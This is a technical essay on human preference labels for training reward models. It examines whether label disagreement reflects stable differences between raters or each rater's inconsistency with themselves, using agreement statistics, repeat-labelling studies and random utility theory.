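Even good calibration on Anthropic's pairs might not carry over to Gemini Nano's responses. Anthropic's researchers trusted their own results only for responses like those in training. *CHARM* (2025) found that reward models score some language models' responses higher than their win rates in human votes would justify. Recalibrating the reward models with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between models' answers, reduced this bias, including for two language models not used in the recalibration. If a reward model overscored all of Gemini Nano's answers equally, the error would cancel out of the difference between any two scores, but a bias toward one feature, such as length, wouldn't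 cancel when the answers differed in that feature.

Standard benchmarks can't settle the question either. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model has to identify the best of four responses. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated, but the relationship was imperfect and was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise constraints. The benchmark compares a model's confidence with an answer key rather than with the share of people who prefer each response, so a model could do well on it and still be wrong about how many people would choose the physics paragraph. Thies and colleagues also describe work with a more relevant target, in which Halpern and colleagues train a set of reward functions so that their combined predictions match the split among annotators.

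### Comparing 0.62 with other measures

Studies of human raters often report a different statistic, so comparing them with the simulator requires a conversion. One common choice is kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If half of all labels favour the first response, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 2a − 1, so the simulator's agreement of 0.62 gives a kappa of 0.24. Researchers can usually ensure this balance by shuffling the order of the responses. If 70% of labels favoured the first response instead, chance agreement would be 0.58, and the same 0.62 would give a kappa of only about 0.10.

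Other studies compare two groups, such as experts and paid raters. If one group favours the first response with probability p and the other with probability q, their labels match with probability 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2), a formula that follows from the analysis in *How Humans Help LLMs*. This equals repeat agreement when p and q are equal. Unlike repeat agreement, it falls below 0.5 when the groups lean in opposite directions. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their raters about 63% of the time, but this figure mixes the variation within each group with any difference in standards between them, so its closeness to 0.62 means little.

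A third measure is how often one rater's label matches the majority of three others. At p = 0.745, the majority of three favours the first response with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or 0.838. The extra label matches it with probability 0.745 × 0.838 + 0.255 × 0.162, or about 0.666. The general formula, with c standing for 2a − 1, is

match rate = 1/2 + c(3 − c)/4.

For queries that are all equally hard, the measures line up as follows:

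| Choice probability | Score gap | Repeat agreement | Kappa | Match with majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 0.745 | 1.07 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

Majority votes cancel some of the noise, so the match rate is higher than repeat agreement between the two extremes. Some studies report the error of a held-out label, which is 1 minus the match rate, or about 0.33 at p = 0.745.

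Dubois and colleagues reported a match rate of 66% for the people who labelled data for AlpacaFarm, close to the 66.6% the formula gives for the simulator. Neither team made this comparison, which is calculated from the published figures and assumes that all queries are equally hard. If the simulator's standard deviation of 0.14 reflects real differences between queries, its match rate falls to 64.6%, whatever the exact mix of easy and hard queries.

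The human match rate of 66% implies a repeat agreement of about 0.62 if the queries were equally hard, and up to 0.66 if people were unanimous on some and evenly split on the rest. The simulator's figure is at the bottom of that range. But the two studies used different queries, and AlpacaFarm's raters had passed a test of their agreement with the researchers, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

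The formula can also be checked against AlpacaFarm's simulated raters, whose held-out error was 0.26. If every query is equally hard, that error implies a repeat agreement of 0.68. Dubois and colleagues then reversed a random quarter of the labels, which halves the lead on every query and so divides c by four. Repeat agreement should then fall to about 0.55 and held-out error should rise to 0.43, which matches the error they measured.

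## Do raters disagree with one another more than with themselves?

The pool argument assumes that one person seldom gives different answers to the same query. Researchers can test this by repeating questions, and a short calculation gives the level of consistency the argument requires. In most tasks tested so far, people are less consistent than this, but few of those tests involve choices between a language model's responses.

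### Splitting the variation in a label

Suppose that each time rater r sees a query, they pick the first response with probability p_r. For the crayon answer, this might be 0.95 for the parent and 0.10 for the physics enthusiast. The pool's choice probability, π, is the average of p_r over all raters. If a label counts as 1 when it favours the first response and 0 otherwise, its variance (the usual measure of spread) is π(1 − π). This variance has two parts:

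π(1 − π) = average of p_r(1 − p_r) + variance of p_r across raters.

The first part is within-rater noise, which is zero if each rater always repeats their own answer. The second is inter-rater variation, which is zero if all raters have the same p_r. The two parts add up to π − π² because the first equals π minus the average of p_r², the second equals the average of p_r² minus π², and the average of p_r² cancels.

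Very different pools can have the same total variance. Suppose the crayon answer gets 74.5% of the labels, so the variance is 0.19. If 74.5% of raters always choose it and the rest never do, all of the variance is between raters. If every rater chooses it 74.5% of the time, all of the variance is within raters. In a more realistic pool, about 81% of raters might usually choose the crayons, with each rater giving their usual answer 90% of the time. The variance then splits almost evenly, with 0.09 within raters and 0.10 between them.

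Nobody can observe p_r directly, but agreement rates are enough to calculate the split. Let s be self-agreement averaged over raters, and let a be the chance that two different raters give the same label. Then s is 1 minus twice the within-rater noise, and a is 1 minus twice the total variance. It follows that

share of variance due to inter-rater variation = (s − a) / (1 − a).

This share is more than half only if s is greater than (1 + a)/2, which means raters must contradict themselves less than half as often as they contradict each other. If agreement between raters is 0.62, they contradict each other 38% of the time, so they must contradict themselves less than 19% of the time. Self-agreement must therefore exceed 0.81, a level a rater reaches by giving their usual answer a little over 89% of the time.

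Variation between raters would make up 61% of the variance (0.23/0.38) if self-agreement were 0.85, but only 34% (0.13/0.38) if it were 0.75. Whether the pool argument's main premise is true therefore depends on a difference of ten percentage points in how consistent people are.

With only two options, two randomly chosen raters match at least half the time, so the threshold (1 + a)/2 is never below 0.75. If raters repeat fewer than three-quarters of their choices, within-rater noise is the larger part, however much they disagree with each other.

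The same formula works for averages over many queries, as long as both agreement rates come from the same queries. It also works for tasks with three or more possible labels, with the chance that two labels differ in place of the variance, although the minimum threshold is then lower. The formula assumes that a rater's second answer is independent of the first, which can fail if the rater remembers the first answer.

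### How much raters disagree, and about what

People who compare language models' responses do disagree with each other. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines two datasets that keep every rater's judgment instead of only the majority's. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four people, who could also declare a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each response separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. The team took the difference between a rater's two scores as that rater's preference.

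A pair counted as diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters had significant preferences in opposite directions on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

Agreement was also low by the usual statistic. Quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences on a scale more heavily than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The simulator's kappa of 0.24 is close to the MultiPref figure but measures something different, because the simulator has no ties or degrees of preference.

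The team then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair could have more than one cause. These were the most common:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
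| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Whether a response is safe | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual tastes rather than their mistakes. One pair of responses, for example, explained Schrödinger's cat at two levels of difficulty.

This shows that raters had understandable reasons to choose differently, but not that each would make the same choice again. A person might want a long answer on Monday and a short one on Friday. Both datasets record only one judgment per rater for each pair, so a lasting preference for short answers looks the same as a passing one. The categories also depend on how the researchers interpreted each case. When three of them sorted the same pairs independently, they agreed moderately (kappa of about 0.59).

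Other evidence shows that some differences between raters last. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied four annotators who decided whether one sentence followed from another and explained each decision. Agreement between any two annotators was modest, with kappas from 0.31 to 0.41, and the annotators used the labels at different rates. The team trained a classifier to identify the annotator from a label and its explanation. It was right 57% of the time with a single example, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% when it averaged 50 examples from the same person.

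Raters therefore do differ from one another, and researchers can detect the differences with enough labels from each person. But much of what identified these annotators may have been their writing style rather than their decisions. Someone can also be identified from 50 examples even if no single label is very predictable, so the experiment can't show whether raters disagree more with one another than with themselves.

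### Asking the same person twice

Researchers rarely ask the same rater the same question twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. More than half of those were about machine translation.

The test closest to ordinary preference labelling comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like it when a chatbot uses what it remembers about them. Participants compared two responses to a question from their own ChatGPT history. The same model wrote both, but had access to the participant's personal details for only one. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

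When raters judged 75 comparisons a second time, they preferred the same response in 51 of them, or 68%. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called a response much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The researchers used only the strong preferences in their modelling experiments.

Self-agreement of 68% is below the 75% minimum, which would mean that these people's own inconsistency outweighs any differences between them. But the figure comes from only 75 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and the margin is wider if we account for only ten people having made them. Participants could also answer that the two responses were about the same, and a tie the second time counted as inconsistent. In the main study, 18% of judgments were ties. If the same share of the repeats were ties, and a forced choice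 would have split them evenly between consistent and inconsistent answers, self-agreement would be about 77%, which is above the minimum but still below 0.81.

The study can't show how much raters disagree with one another, because each participant judged responses to their own questions and nobody else judged the same pairs. A language model had also selected pairs in which the personal details made a substantial difference, so the responses differed in an unusual way.

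Other repeat tests have more labels and measure both kinds of agreement, but they ask people to classify a single text. For *Consistency is Key*, 16 crowdworkers labelled 50 texts in each of four tasks, then did so again two weeks later. They judged whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether an expression referred to something. The researchers chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

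In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked speakers of German and English to mark 96 texts as hateful or not, then to mark them again at least two weeks later. Half of the texts were in the other language the second time. The results cover 22 people who passed every attention check.

The largest set of repeat labels comes from comments that Google's Jigsaw unit had people rate as toxic or not. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) used 100,696 of these labels to estimate how often raters depart from their usual answer. On comments where only 55% to 60% of raters gave the more common label, raters contradicted themselves 29% of the time, while two different raters would contradict each other about 49% of the time.

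The formula gives the following split for each task. The thresholds and shares are calculated from the published agreement rates:

| Task | Agreement between raters | Self-agreement | Threshold | Inter-rater share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 84.2% | 19% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 81.8% | 15% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.6% | 72.6% | 79.3% | 34% |
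| Whether an expression refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% | 88.1% | 18% |
| Hate speech | 64.2% | 74.5% | 82.1% | 29% |
| Toxicity, closely divided comments | about 51% | 70.9% | about 76% | about 40% |

Raters agree with themselves more than with one another in every row, so there is some variation between raters in every task. But that variation never reaches the threshold, and it is always smaller than the noise within raters.

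The low self-agreement doesn't seem to be due to a few careless raters. In *Consistency is Key*, raters' overall self-agreement ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%, so even the most consistent rater was below 83.4%, the threshold for the four tasks combined. Self-agreement varied much more among the hate speech raters. One repeated only 20% of their labels, so far below chance that they may have confused the two options. Without that rater, average self-agreement would rise to about 77%, still below the threshold.

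Changing the language didn't cause the inconsistency either. People repeated 76.9% of their labels when the language changed and 72.3% when it stayed the same.

Gordon and colleagues also describe a task in which differences between raters accounted for the larger part of the disagreement. People sorted web pages into five categories according to how much adult content they had. The 5,840 repeat labels imply that raters departed from their usual answer only about 5% of the time, and so contradicted themselves about 10% of the time. But on average, only 79% of raters gave a page its most common label. If all the pages were equally hard, two raters would contradict each other at least a third of the time, and differences between raters would account for about 70% of the disagreement. If the disagreement was concentrated on a few pages, that share could be as low as about half. Gordon and colleagues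 attribute nearly all of the disagreement to differences between raters.

### Are preferences steadier than classifications?

People could be either more or less consistent with themselves when they choose between two responses than when they classify a text. Someone who labels a comment as toxic has to remember where they draw the line, and that line can move between sessions. When comparing two responses, a rater sees both at once and may have a lasting preference for short answers or plain language. But responses are often long, and a rater who skims them may notice different parts each time. Raters also have to choose when both answers are good, and they may have no reason to pick the same one again.

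Machine translation is a closer comparison, because judges there often decide which of two translations of a sentence is better. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) reported that judges who saw the same pair of translations twice had low agreement with their own earlier choices. This suggests that showing people both options isn't enough to make them consistent. However, translations of one sentence are often nearly alike, while two responses from a language model can differ in length, approach and opinion.

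*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Annotators rated how similar two model responses were on a five-point scale. Each annotator's ratings were highly stable when they saw the same pair again in reverse order after a substantial delay. Different annotators agreed less well, with ratings of overall similarity within one point of each other in 78% of comparisons. So people can reach a stable judgment about two model responses. But similarity is partly a matter of observation, and a person can be certain two answers are very different without knowing which one they prefer.

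The self-consistency figure in *PRISM-X* compares people's ratings with their rankings from the same trial, without repeating a question, so it doesn't help show whether raters disagree with one another more than with themselves.

### Memory and the time between questions

If a rater remembers their first answer and simply gives it again, self-agreement comes out too high. Suppose this happens on a fraction m of the repeats, and the rater judges the rest afresh. Then

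measured self-agreement = m + (1 − m) × true self-agreement.

If raters' true self-agreement is 0.75 and they remember 24% of their first answers, their measured self-agreement would rise to 0.81. Differences between raters would then appear to account for half of the variance when they really account for about a third.

In most of the papers that *Consistency is Key* reviewed, annotators saw repeated items in the same session, when they might still remember their first answers. Two of the reviewed papers compared different delays, one up to a few days and the other up to a month, and both found that consistency fell as the delay grew. Fading memory would explain this, though people may also change their minds. The hate speech study found no further decline after two weeks, although from few data points, so a delay of that length may be enough to limit the effect of memory.

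Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* may still have remembered a striking answer to their own question after three days. If they remembered some of their choices, their true consistency was even lower than the test measured. Memory therefore can't explain why people fell short of the threshold in that study or in the two-week tests.

A rater's state while working, which includes mood and attention, is harder to separate from their preferences. The parent might choose the crayon answer when tired and the physics paragraph when rested. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) lets the Bradley–Terry scores depend on this state. A reward model then learns a choice probability averaged over all the states that raters were in.

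The timing of a repeat test determines whether this variation counts as disagreement between raters or within one rater. If the parent answers twice in one tired evening, both labels favour the crayons and the preference looks stable. If a rested rater chooses physics twice that same evening, the two raters appear to differ in taste. If the parent instead repeats the test two weeks later, they may be rested and choose physics, and the same variation counts as within-rater noise. Single-session tests therefore favour the pool argument for a second reason besides memory.

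Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on states that many raters share. If raters' moods vary independently around a typical state, their effects on the labels mostly average out. But if a stressful workplace shifts most raters' moods in the same direction, collecting more labels won't remove the effect. The two-part split would also need a third part, because labels from different raters would no longer be independent.

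Their paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but doesn't measure such an effect. In the hate speech study, the majority label stayed the same between the two rounds for 88% of texts, compared with 75% for individual raters. Much of the inconsistency therefore cancelled out across people, which wouldn't happen if everyone had shifted in the same way. That study wasn't designed to create stressful conditions, so it can't rule out a shared shift elsewhere.

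### Raters without a settled preference

Some inconsistency may arise because people have no preference to report. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on survey research dating back to Philip Converse's 1964 study of political opinion. Converse found that many people's answers to the same question months apart were only weakly related, as though they had never formed an opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People also build preferences on the spot from whatever seems important at the time, so even sincere answers can change.

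Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether individuals rated similar items consistently in two datasets that use 100-point scales. In PRISM, people rate a model's responses, and in PluriHarms they rate how harmful a prompt is. When one person had rated two similar items, the team counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. Ratings were inconsistent in 20% of the PRISM comparisons and 36% of those in PluriHarms.

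Most of these comparisons involve similar prompts rather than identical ones, so the percentages aren't rates of self-disagreement. In PluriHarms, none of the prompts were identical, and in four of the seven pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a difference in scores could be a sensible judgment. Some differences are still hard to defend. One person gave the maximum harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

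Ghafouri and colleagues selected 44 cases from the PRISM data in which a person rated the same response to the same prompt more than once and gave different ratings. Because they selected only cases where the ratings differed, the sample can't show how often people are consistent, but it does show the kinds of content they rated inconsistently. One person rated a simple reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of the cases as non-attitudes and 32% as preferences built on the spot.

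A rater can also change a rating without changing which response they prefer. Someone who lowers their score for the crayon answer from 87 to 54 will still choose it if they give the physics paragraph 40. Counting changes in the ratings of single responses can therefore overestimate how often preference labels would flip.

A repeated label would mean different things under these two causes. A person who chooses the crayons in 75% of situations because they care about both simplicity and accuracy has a real but weak preference. A person with no basis for choosing between two greetings also gives inconsistent labels, but those labels show nothing about what they value. Both cases count as within-rater noise in the variance split, and neither supports the claim that labels vary because raters differ from one another.

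*Consistency is Key* tried to separate these explanations by comparing how well raters agreed with each other and with themselves on each text. If raters disagree with each other but are individually consistent, the text probably divides opinion. If they also contradict themselves, it is probably ambiguous or difficult. Agreement between raters was low on about half of the texts, and raters were individually consistent on only 28% of those. Researchers also judged which texts were subjective and which were ambiguous, but their judgments didn't predict either kind of agreement. Plausible reasons for disagreement, like those Zhang and colleagues identified, may therefore be poor predictors of whether a person would give the same label again.

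### Which queries fit the pool argument

The claim that variation comes mainly from differences between raters is not well supported as a general rule. In most direct tests, people contradicted themselves on roughly a quarter of the items, which conflicts with the claim's assumption that a person is unlikely to answer the same query differently. For choices between model responses, the best evidence is 75 repeats from ten people, which is enough to cast doubt on the assumption but too little to estimate reliably how often people contradict themselves.

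The answer probably also depends on the query. When one response is clearly better, nearly everyone chooses it every time. When two responses are almost equally good, most of the variation probably comes from raters being inconsistent with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, people repeated their slight preferences only 59% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

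The claim is most plausible when two responses differ in an obvious way and people have strong, opposing views about the difference. The pairs with significant preferences on both sides, which make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2, fit this description. If raters split evenly on such a pair, the threshold is at its minimum of 75%. The strong preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had a self-agreement of 74%, which would put variation between raters at about 48% of the variance, or somewhat more if some of the second answers were ties. This estimate is rough because it combines different people and different queries, but it suggests that variation between raters and variation within raters may be about equal even where the claim is most plausible.

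Active exploration may shift the labels toward closely matched pairs, since double Thompson sampling tends to pick closer pairs as it improves. People would often hesitate over such pairs, so a human pool's labels would vary partly because each rater was undecided.

The simulator may also vary too little on the queries that divide people most. Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry reward models made about equally decisive predictions on pairs that divided people and pairs where people agreed, even when the training data included every individual label. If the Gemini Pro simulator has the same fault, it would give nearly the same label every time to some queries on which real raters are firmly split.

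## Can labels alone distinguish a pool from one inconsistent rater?

A pool of consistent raters who disagree with each other may produce the same preference labels as one inconsistent rater. Dwaracherla and colleagues inferred a pool from a repeat agreement of 0.62, but one inconsistent rater could also produce that figure. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know which labels came from the same person.

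### Three populations with one choice probability

The crayons get 74.5% of the labels in all three populations described earlier. The first consists of firm raters, who never change their answer. The second consists of identical raters, who each choose the crayons 74.5% of the time. The third is a mixture in which 80.6% of raters usually choose the crayons, but every rater departs from their usual answer one time in ten.

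| Population | A label favours the crayons | Labels from two different raters match | Two labels from the same rater match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm raters | 0.745 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Identical, wavering raters | 0.745 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Mixture | 0.745 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

If a developer collects one label from each of a million raters, all three populations supply independent labels, about 74.5% of which favour the crayons. Adding more raters makes the estimate of that share more precise but gives no information about individuals. Comparing labels from different raters doesn't help either, because the chance that two labels match is 0.745² + 0.255² in every population.

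Only the last column differs. Asking ten raters the same question twice would separate the extremes. Firm raters would all repeat their first answer, while the chance that ten wavering raters would all do so is 0.62¹⁰, or less than 1%.

The DeepMind team couldn't run this test, because their simulator has no individual raters. Its agreement score of 0.62 measures self-agreement if the simulator stands for one person, and agreement between raters if it stands for a pool. A higher or lower score would fit both interpretations equally well, so the labels alone can't show which is right.

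Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that better statistical methods can't remove this limit. They count a label as +1 if it favours the first response and −1 if it favours the second, and define persistent disagreement as the variance of raters' average labels. It is 0.76 for the firm raters, 0.40 for the mixture and 0 for the identical raters. (This is four times the inter-rater part of the variance split, where labels count as 1 or 0.) One anonymous label per rater determines only the overall average, here 0.49, so persistent disagreement could be anything from 0 to 1 − 0.49², or 0.76. A test that uses only such labels can't reliably do better than chance at telling two of these populations apart.

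Repeated labels remove the ambiguity, because the gap between self-agreement and agreement between raters, 0.20 for the mixture, is exactly half the persistent disagreement.

A pool may also include raters with no preference. Suppose 49% of raters always choose the crayons and the other 51% don't care but have to choose, so they toss a coin. The crayons again get 74.5% of the labels. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that a forced choice looks the same in the data as a decisive one, although it may deserve less moral weight. Repeating the query wouldn't identify the coin-tossers, because people who waver between two real preferences can produce the same pattern. Saravanan and colleagues show that researchers can measure the group with no preference by letting raters decline to choose.

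### Two interpretations of a random choice

The Bradley–Terry model doesn't settle the question, because it can describe one person's errors or a crowd's differing tastes. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a chooser who adds a random number to each response's score and picks the response with the higher total. If the random numbers are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the exact choice probability.

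Suppose the crayons score 2.07 and the physics paragraph 1.00, and the random additions are 0.2 and 1.8. The totals are 2.27 and 2.80, so the chooser picks physics. The additions could be one rater's passing reactions, which would be different next time, or the lasting tastes of the physics enthusiast, who would choose physics every time. The crayons win 74.5% of the choices whether one inconsistent rater chooses on many occasions or many people with lasting tastes choose once each.

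Both interpretations have a long history. The psychologist Duncan Luce's theory gives each person a value function that explains that person's choice probabilities, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) note in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, described a chooser who has several rankings in mind and draws one at random for each decision. The mathematics is the same if each ranking belongs to a different person and one person is picked at random to answer.

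The economist Daniel McFadden developed the population version into a practical method. He explained in Access Magazine that when people's tastes vary, a change in the cost of an option makes some of them switch, which produces predictable choice probabilities. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) states that the randomness in this version applies to a randomly chosen member of society, not to any particular person. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) allows both interpretations and links the population one to data in which each round of observations comes from different people.

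This theory is the best defence of the pool interpretation. A population of perfectly consistent people could produce exactly the simulator's labels, but so could one inconsistent person, so the Bradley–Terry formula is compatible with either.

Researchers could build both versions. In one, each simulated rater would have an identity and a stored set of random additions, which it would reuse whenever a query came back, so self-agreement would be 1. In the other, the program would draw new additions every time, and self-agreement on the crayon query would be 0.62. Both versions would have the same choice probabilities and the same average repeat agreement that the DeepMind team reported.

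Economists have found similar equivalences in more general settings. According to *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models* (2015), Hofbauer and Sandholm proved in 2002 that any random utility model with continuously distributed utilities has the same choice probabilities as a single "representative agent" who likes some variety. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (Caliari and Petri, 2024) shows that if the preferences in the model are sufficiently uncorrelated, a population in which nobody maximises a consistent preference can make the same choices.

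Anonymous labels can sometimes rule out a pool in which every rater has a fixed ranking. Consider three answers, A, B and C, and the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". Anyone with a fixed ranking agrees with either one or two of these statements, so in a pool of such people the three choice probabilities must add up to between 1 and 2. If each were 0.7, the sum would be 2.1, and at least some raters would have to be changing their answers or holding circular preferences. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) traces this kind of condition to Block and Marschak.

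However, passing the test doesn't show that the labels came from a pool, because one person who draws a new ranking for each decision also passes. A Bradley–Terry simulator always passes, since its choice probabilities always match those of some population with fixed rankings.

### Tastes that last from one query to the next

The simulator draws every label independently, so under the pool interpretation, 30,000 queries correspond to 30,000 different people who each answer once. A real rater answers many queries and has the same tastes each time.

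Suppose that 74.5% of raters always choose the longer response, the rest always choose the shorter one, and each rater labels ten queries. A simulator that chooses the longer response with probability 74.5% on every query would choose it all ten times in only about 5% of such batches, and would usually choose it seven or eight times. The overall share of labels for longer responses is the same in both cases, but a learner given the rater's identity with each label could predict the real raters' later choices perfectly after one label from each.

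Xue and colleagues came closer to this with their 100 scripted annotators, who each keep their own error rate and degree of short-sightedness throughout. But their learner stores only the two clips and the label, not which annotator chose, so it has no direct way to use the lasting differences between annotators that the labels reflect.

Lasting tastes also reduce how much a set of labels reveals about the population. Suppose researchers want to estimate how often people choose the longer response, and collect m labels from each rater. If any two labels from the same rater have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimate is larger than with independent labels by a factor of

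1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The factor comes from each label varying both on its own and together with the same rater's m − 1 other labels. With 100 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, so 10,000 labels give the precision of about 1,700 independent ones.

A correlation of 0.05 doesn't require strong tastes. It would arise if half the raters chose the longer response 61% of the time and the other half chose it 39% of the time. How much the correlation matters depends on how many people share the work:

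| Raters | Labels from each | Variance factor | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.00 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.45 | 6,900 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.95 | 1,700 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 50.95 | 200 |

At this correlation, one rater's labels can never provide more information than 20 (1/0.05) independent labels, however many the rater gives. With 100 raters, the margin of error on an even split is about 2.4 percentage points, compared with one point for 10,000 independent labels.

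Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the same formula to raters who share a workplace. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within a group is 0.1, their labels carry only about as much information as 48 independent ones. They note that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF annotators, so both their 0.1 and the 0.05 used here are illustrative.

The formula applies to estimates of a population average. It can greatly overstate the loss when researchers compare two kinds of response using the same raters, because a rater's general liking for length may affect both and partly cancel out. The effect on the exploration experiments could therefore be in either direction. The DeepMind results don't show whether double Thompson sampling would keep its full advantage if a few people supplied most of the labels.

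### Data that would separate the interpretations

The most direct solution is to ask the same raters the same query twice. The result of Saravanan and colleagues requires that each rater have a stable tendency and that memory of the first answer not influence the second. The ordinary labels and the repeats must also come from the same population, so developers can't collect ordinary labels from the public and repeats from a few experts. Even when these conditions hold, lasting disagreement might come from different values or from different understandings of the instructions.

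Rater identifiers can help even when nobody sees a query twice, though Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that RLHF data doesn't reliably include them. Shirali and colleagues divide people into types, each with its own scores for responses, and assume that a continuous rule connects scores to choices. They show that with at least two types and two responses, no method can reliably learn from anonymous labels which response has the higher average score across the population.

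For example, suppose 74.5% of raters prefer the crayons by 10 points. If the other 25.5% prefer physics by 10 points, the average favours the crayons by 4.9. If they prefer physics by 40 points instead, the average favours physics by 2.75. The labels look almost identical in both cases, because a gap of 10 already makes a choice nearly certain. When preferences are this strong, repeated labels wouldn't reveal the difference either.

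Shirali and colleagues also prove that anonymous labels can't provide a consistent estimate of how much the score gap varies between types. Their proof covers M-estimators, a broad class that includes most methods used in practice. Pairs of labels from the same person make an approximate estimate possible. The researchers first train a model to predict the chance that one person will choose particular responses on two queries. They then apply the model to the same query twice and subtract the square of the ordinary choice probability from the result. For the mixture in the first table, the inter-rater variation is 0.655 − 0.555, or 0.10. Dividing by the squared slope of the logistic curve converts this from choice probabilities to scores.

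The two labels in each training pair can come from different queries, so no rater has to answer the same question twice. But the model must extrapolate correctly from pairs of different queries to pairs of identical ones. The conversion to scores is also approximate, and it becomes less accurate the more raters' scores differ.

Developers could instead collect a label from every type of rater on every query. Shirali and colleagues prove that, if the types are equally common and follow the Bradley–Terry model, a method can learn the best policy for the average score from the unanimous queries alone. With more than three types, every consistent method that trains the language model directly with the kind of loss they study must discard any query on which the types disagree. If four types each chose the crayons 74.5% of the time, they would be unanimous only 31% of the time.

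The team tested this approach with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The reward model's agreement with the true average score rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. However, to build the training data, the team repeatedly sampled labels from all three types until all three agreed, so the improvement required many more labels than the ordinary method.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, propose asking each rater to choose among three responses. They assume that a rater scores a response by multiplying each of its features, such as length or politeness, by a personal weight and adding the results. If half the raters give length a weight of 2 and the other half −2, every two-way choice splits evenly, as it would if nobody cared about length.

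Asking raters to choose among three responses reveals the split. Suppose the long response has a length feature of 1, the medium one 0 and the short one −1. The divided pool chooses them 44%, 12% and 44% of the time, while people who don't care about length choose each a third of the time. Few people in the divided pool pick the medium response because it is nobody's favourite.

More generally, Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a 2012 theorem by Fox and others, which says that one such choice from each of infinitely many people determines the full distribution of weights. The theorem has several conditions:

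- People choose by the Bradley–Terry rule extended to three or more options.
- The features vary continuously over a range that includes zero.
- The responses a person sees don't depend on that person's weights.
- Extreme weights are rare enough for the distribution's averages, variances and higher moments to determine it.

The argument also depends on the assumption that scores are a weighted sum. Without it, the low share for the medium response could mean that everyone dislikes medium lengths.

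Many two-way choices from each rater could also reveal the weights. But each rater must make at least as many sufficiently different comparisons as there are features, and a realistic reward model may have thousands of features.

Chidambaram and colleagues compared the two formats using three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated user made one choice, and an algorithm tried to sort users into types and train a model for each type. Three-way choices raised accuracy for the opposed personalities from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% each. Accuracy for the third fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the true types and plenty of data reached 76.0% and 77.3% on the opposed pair, so three-way choices still left a large gap in practice, even though they are sufficient with infinite data.

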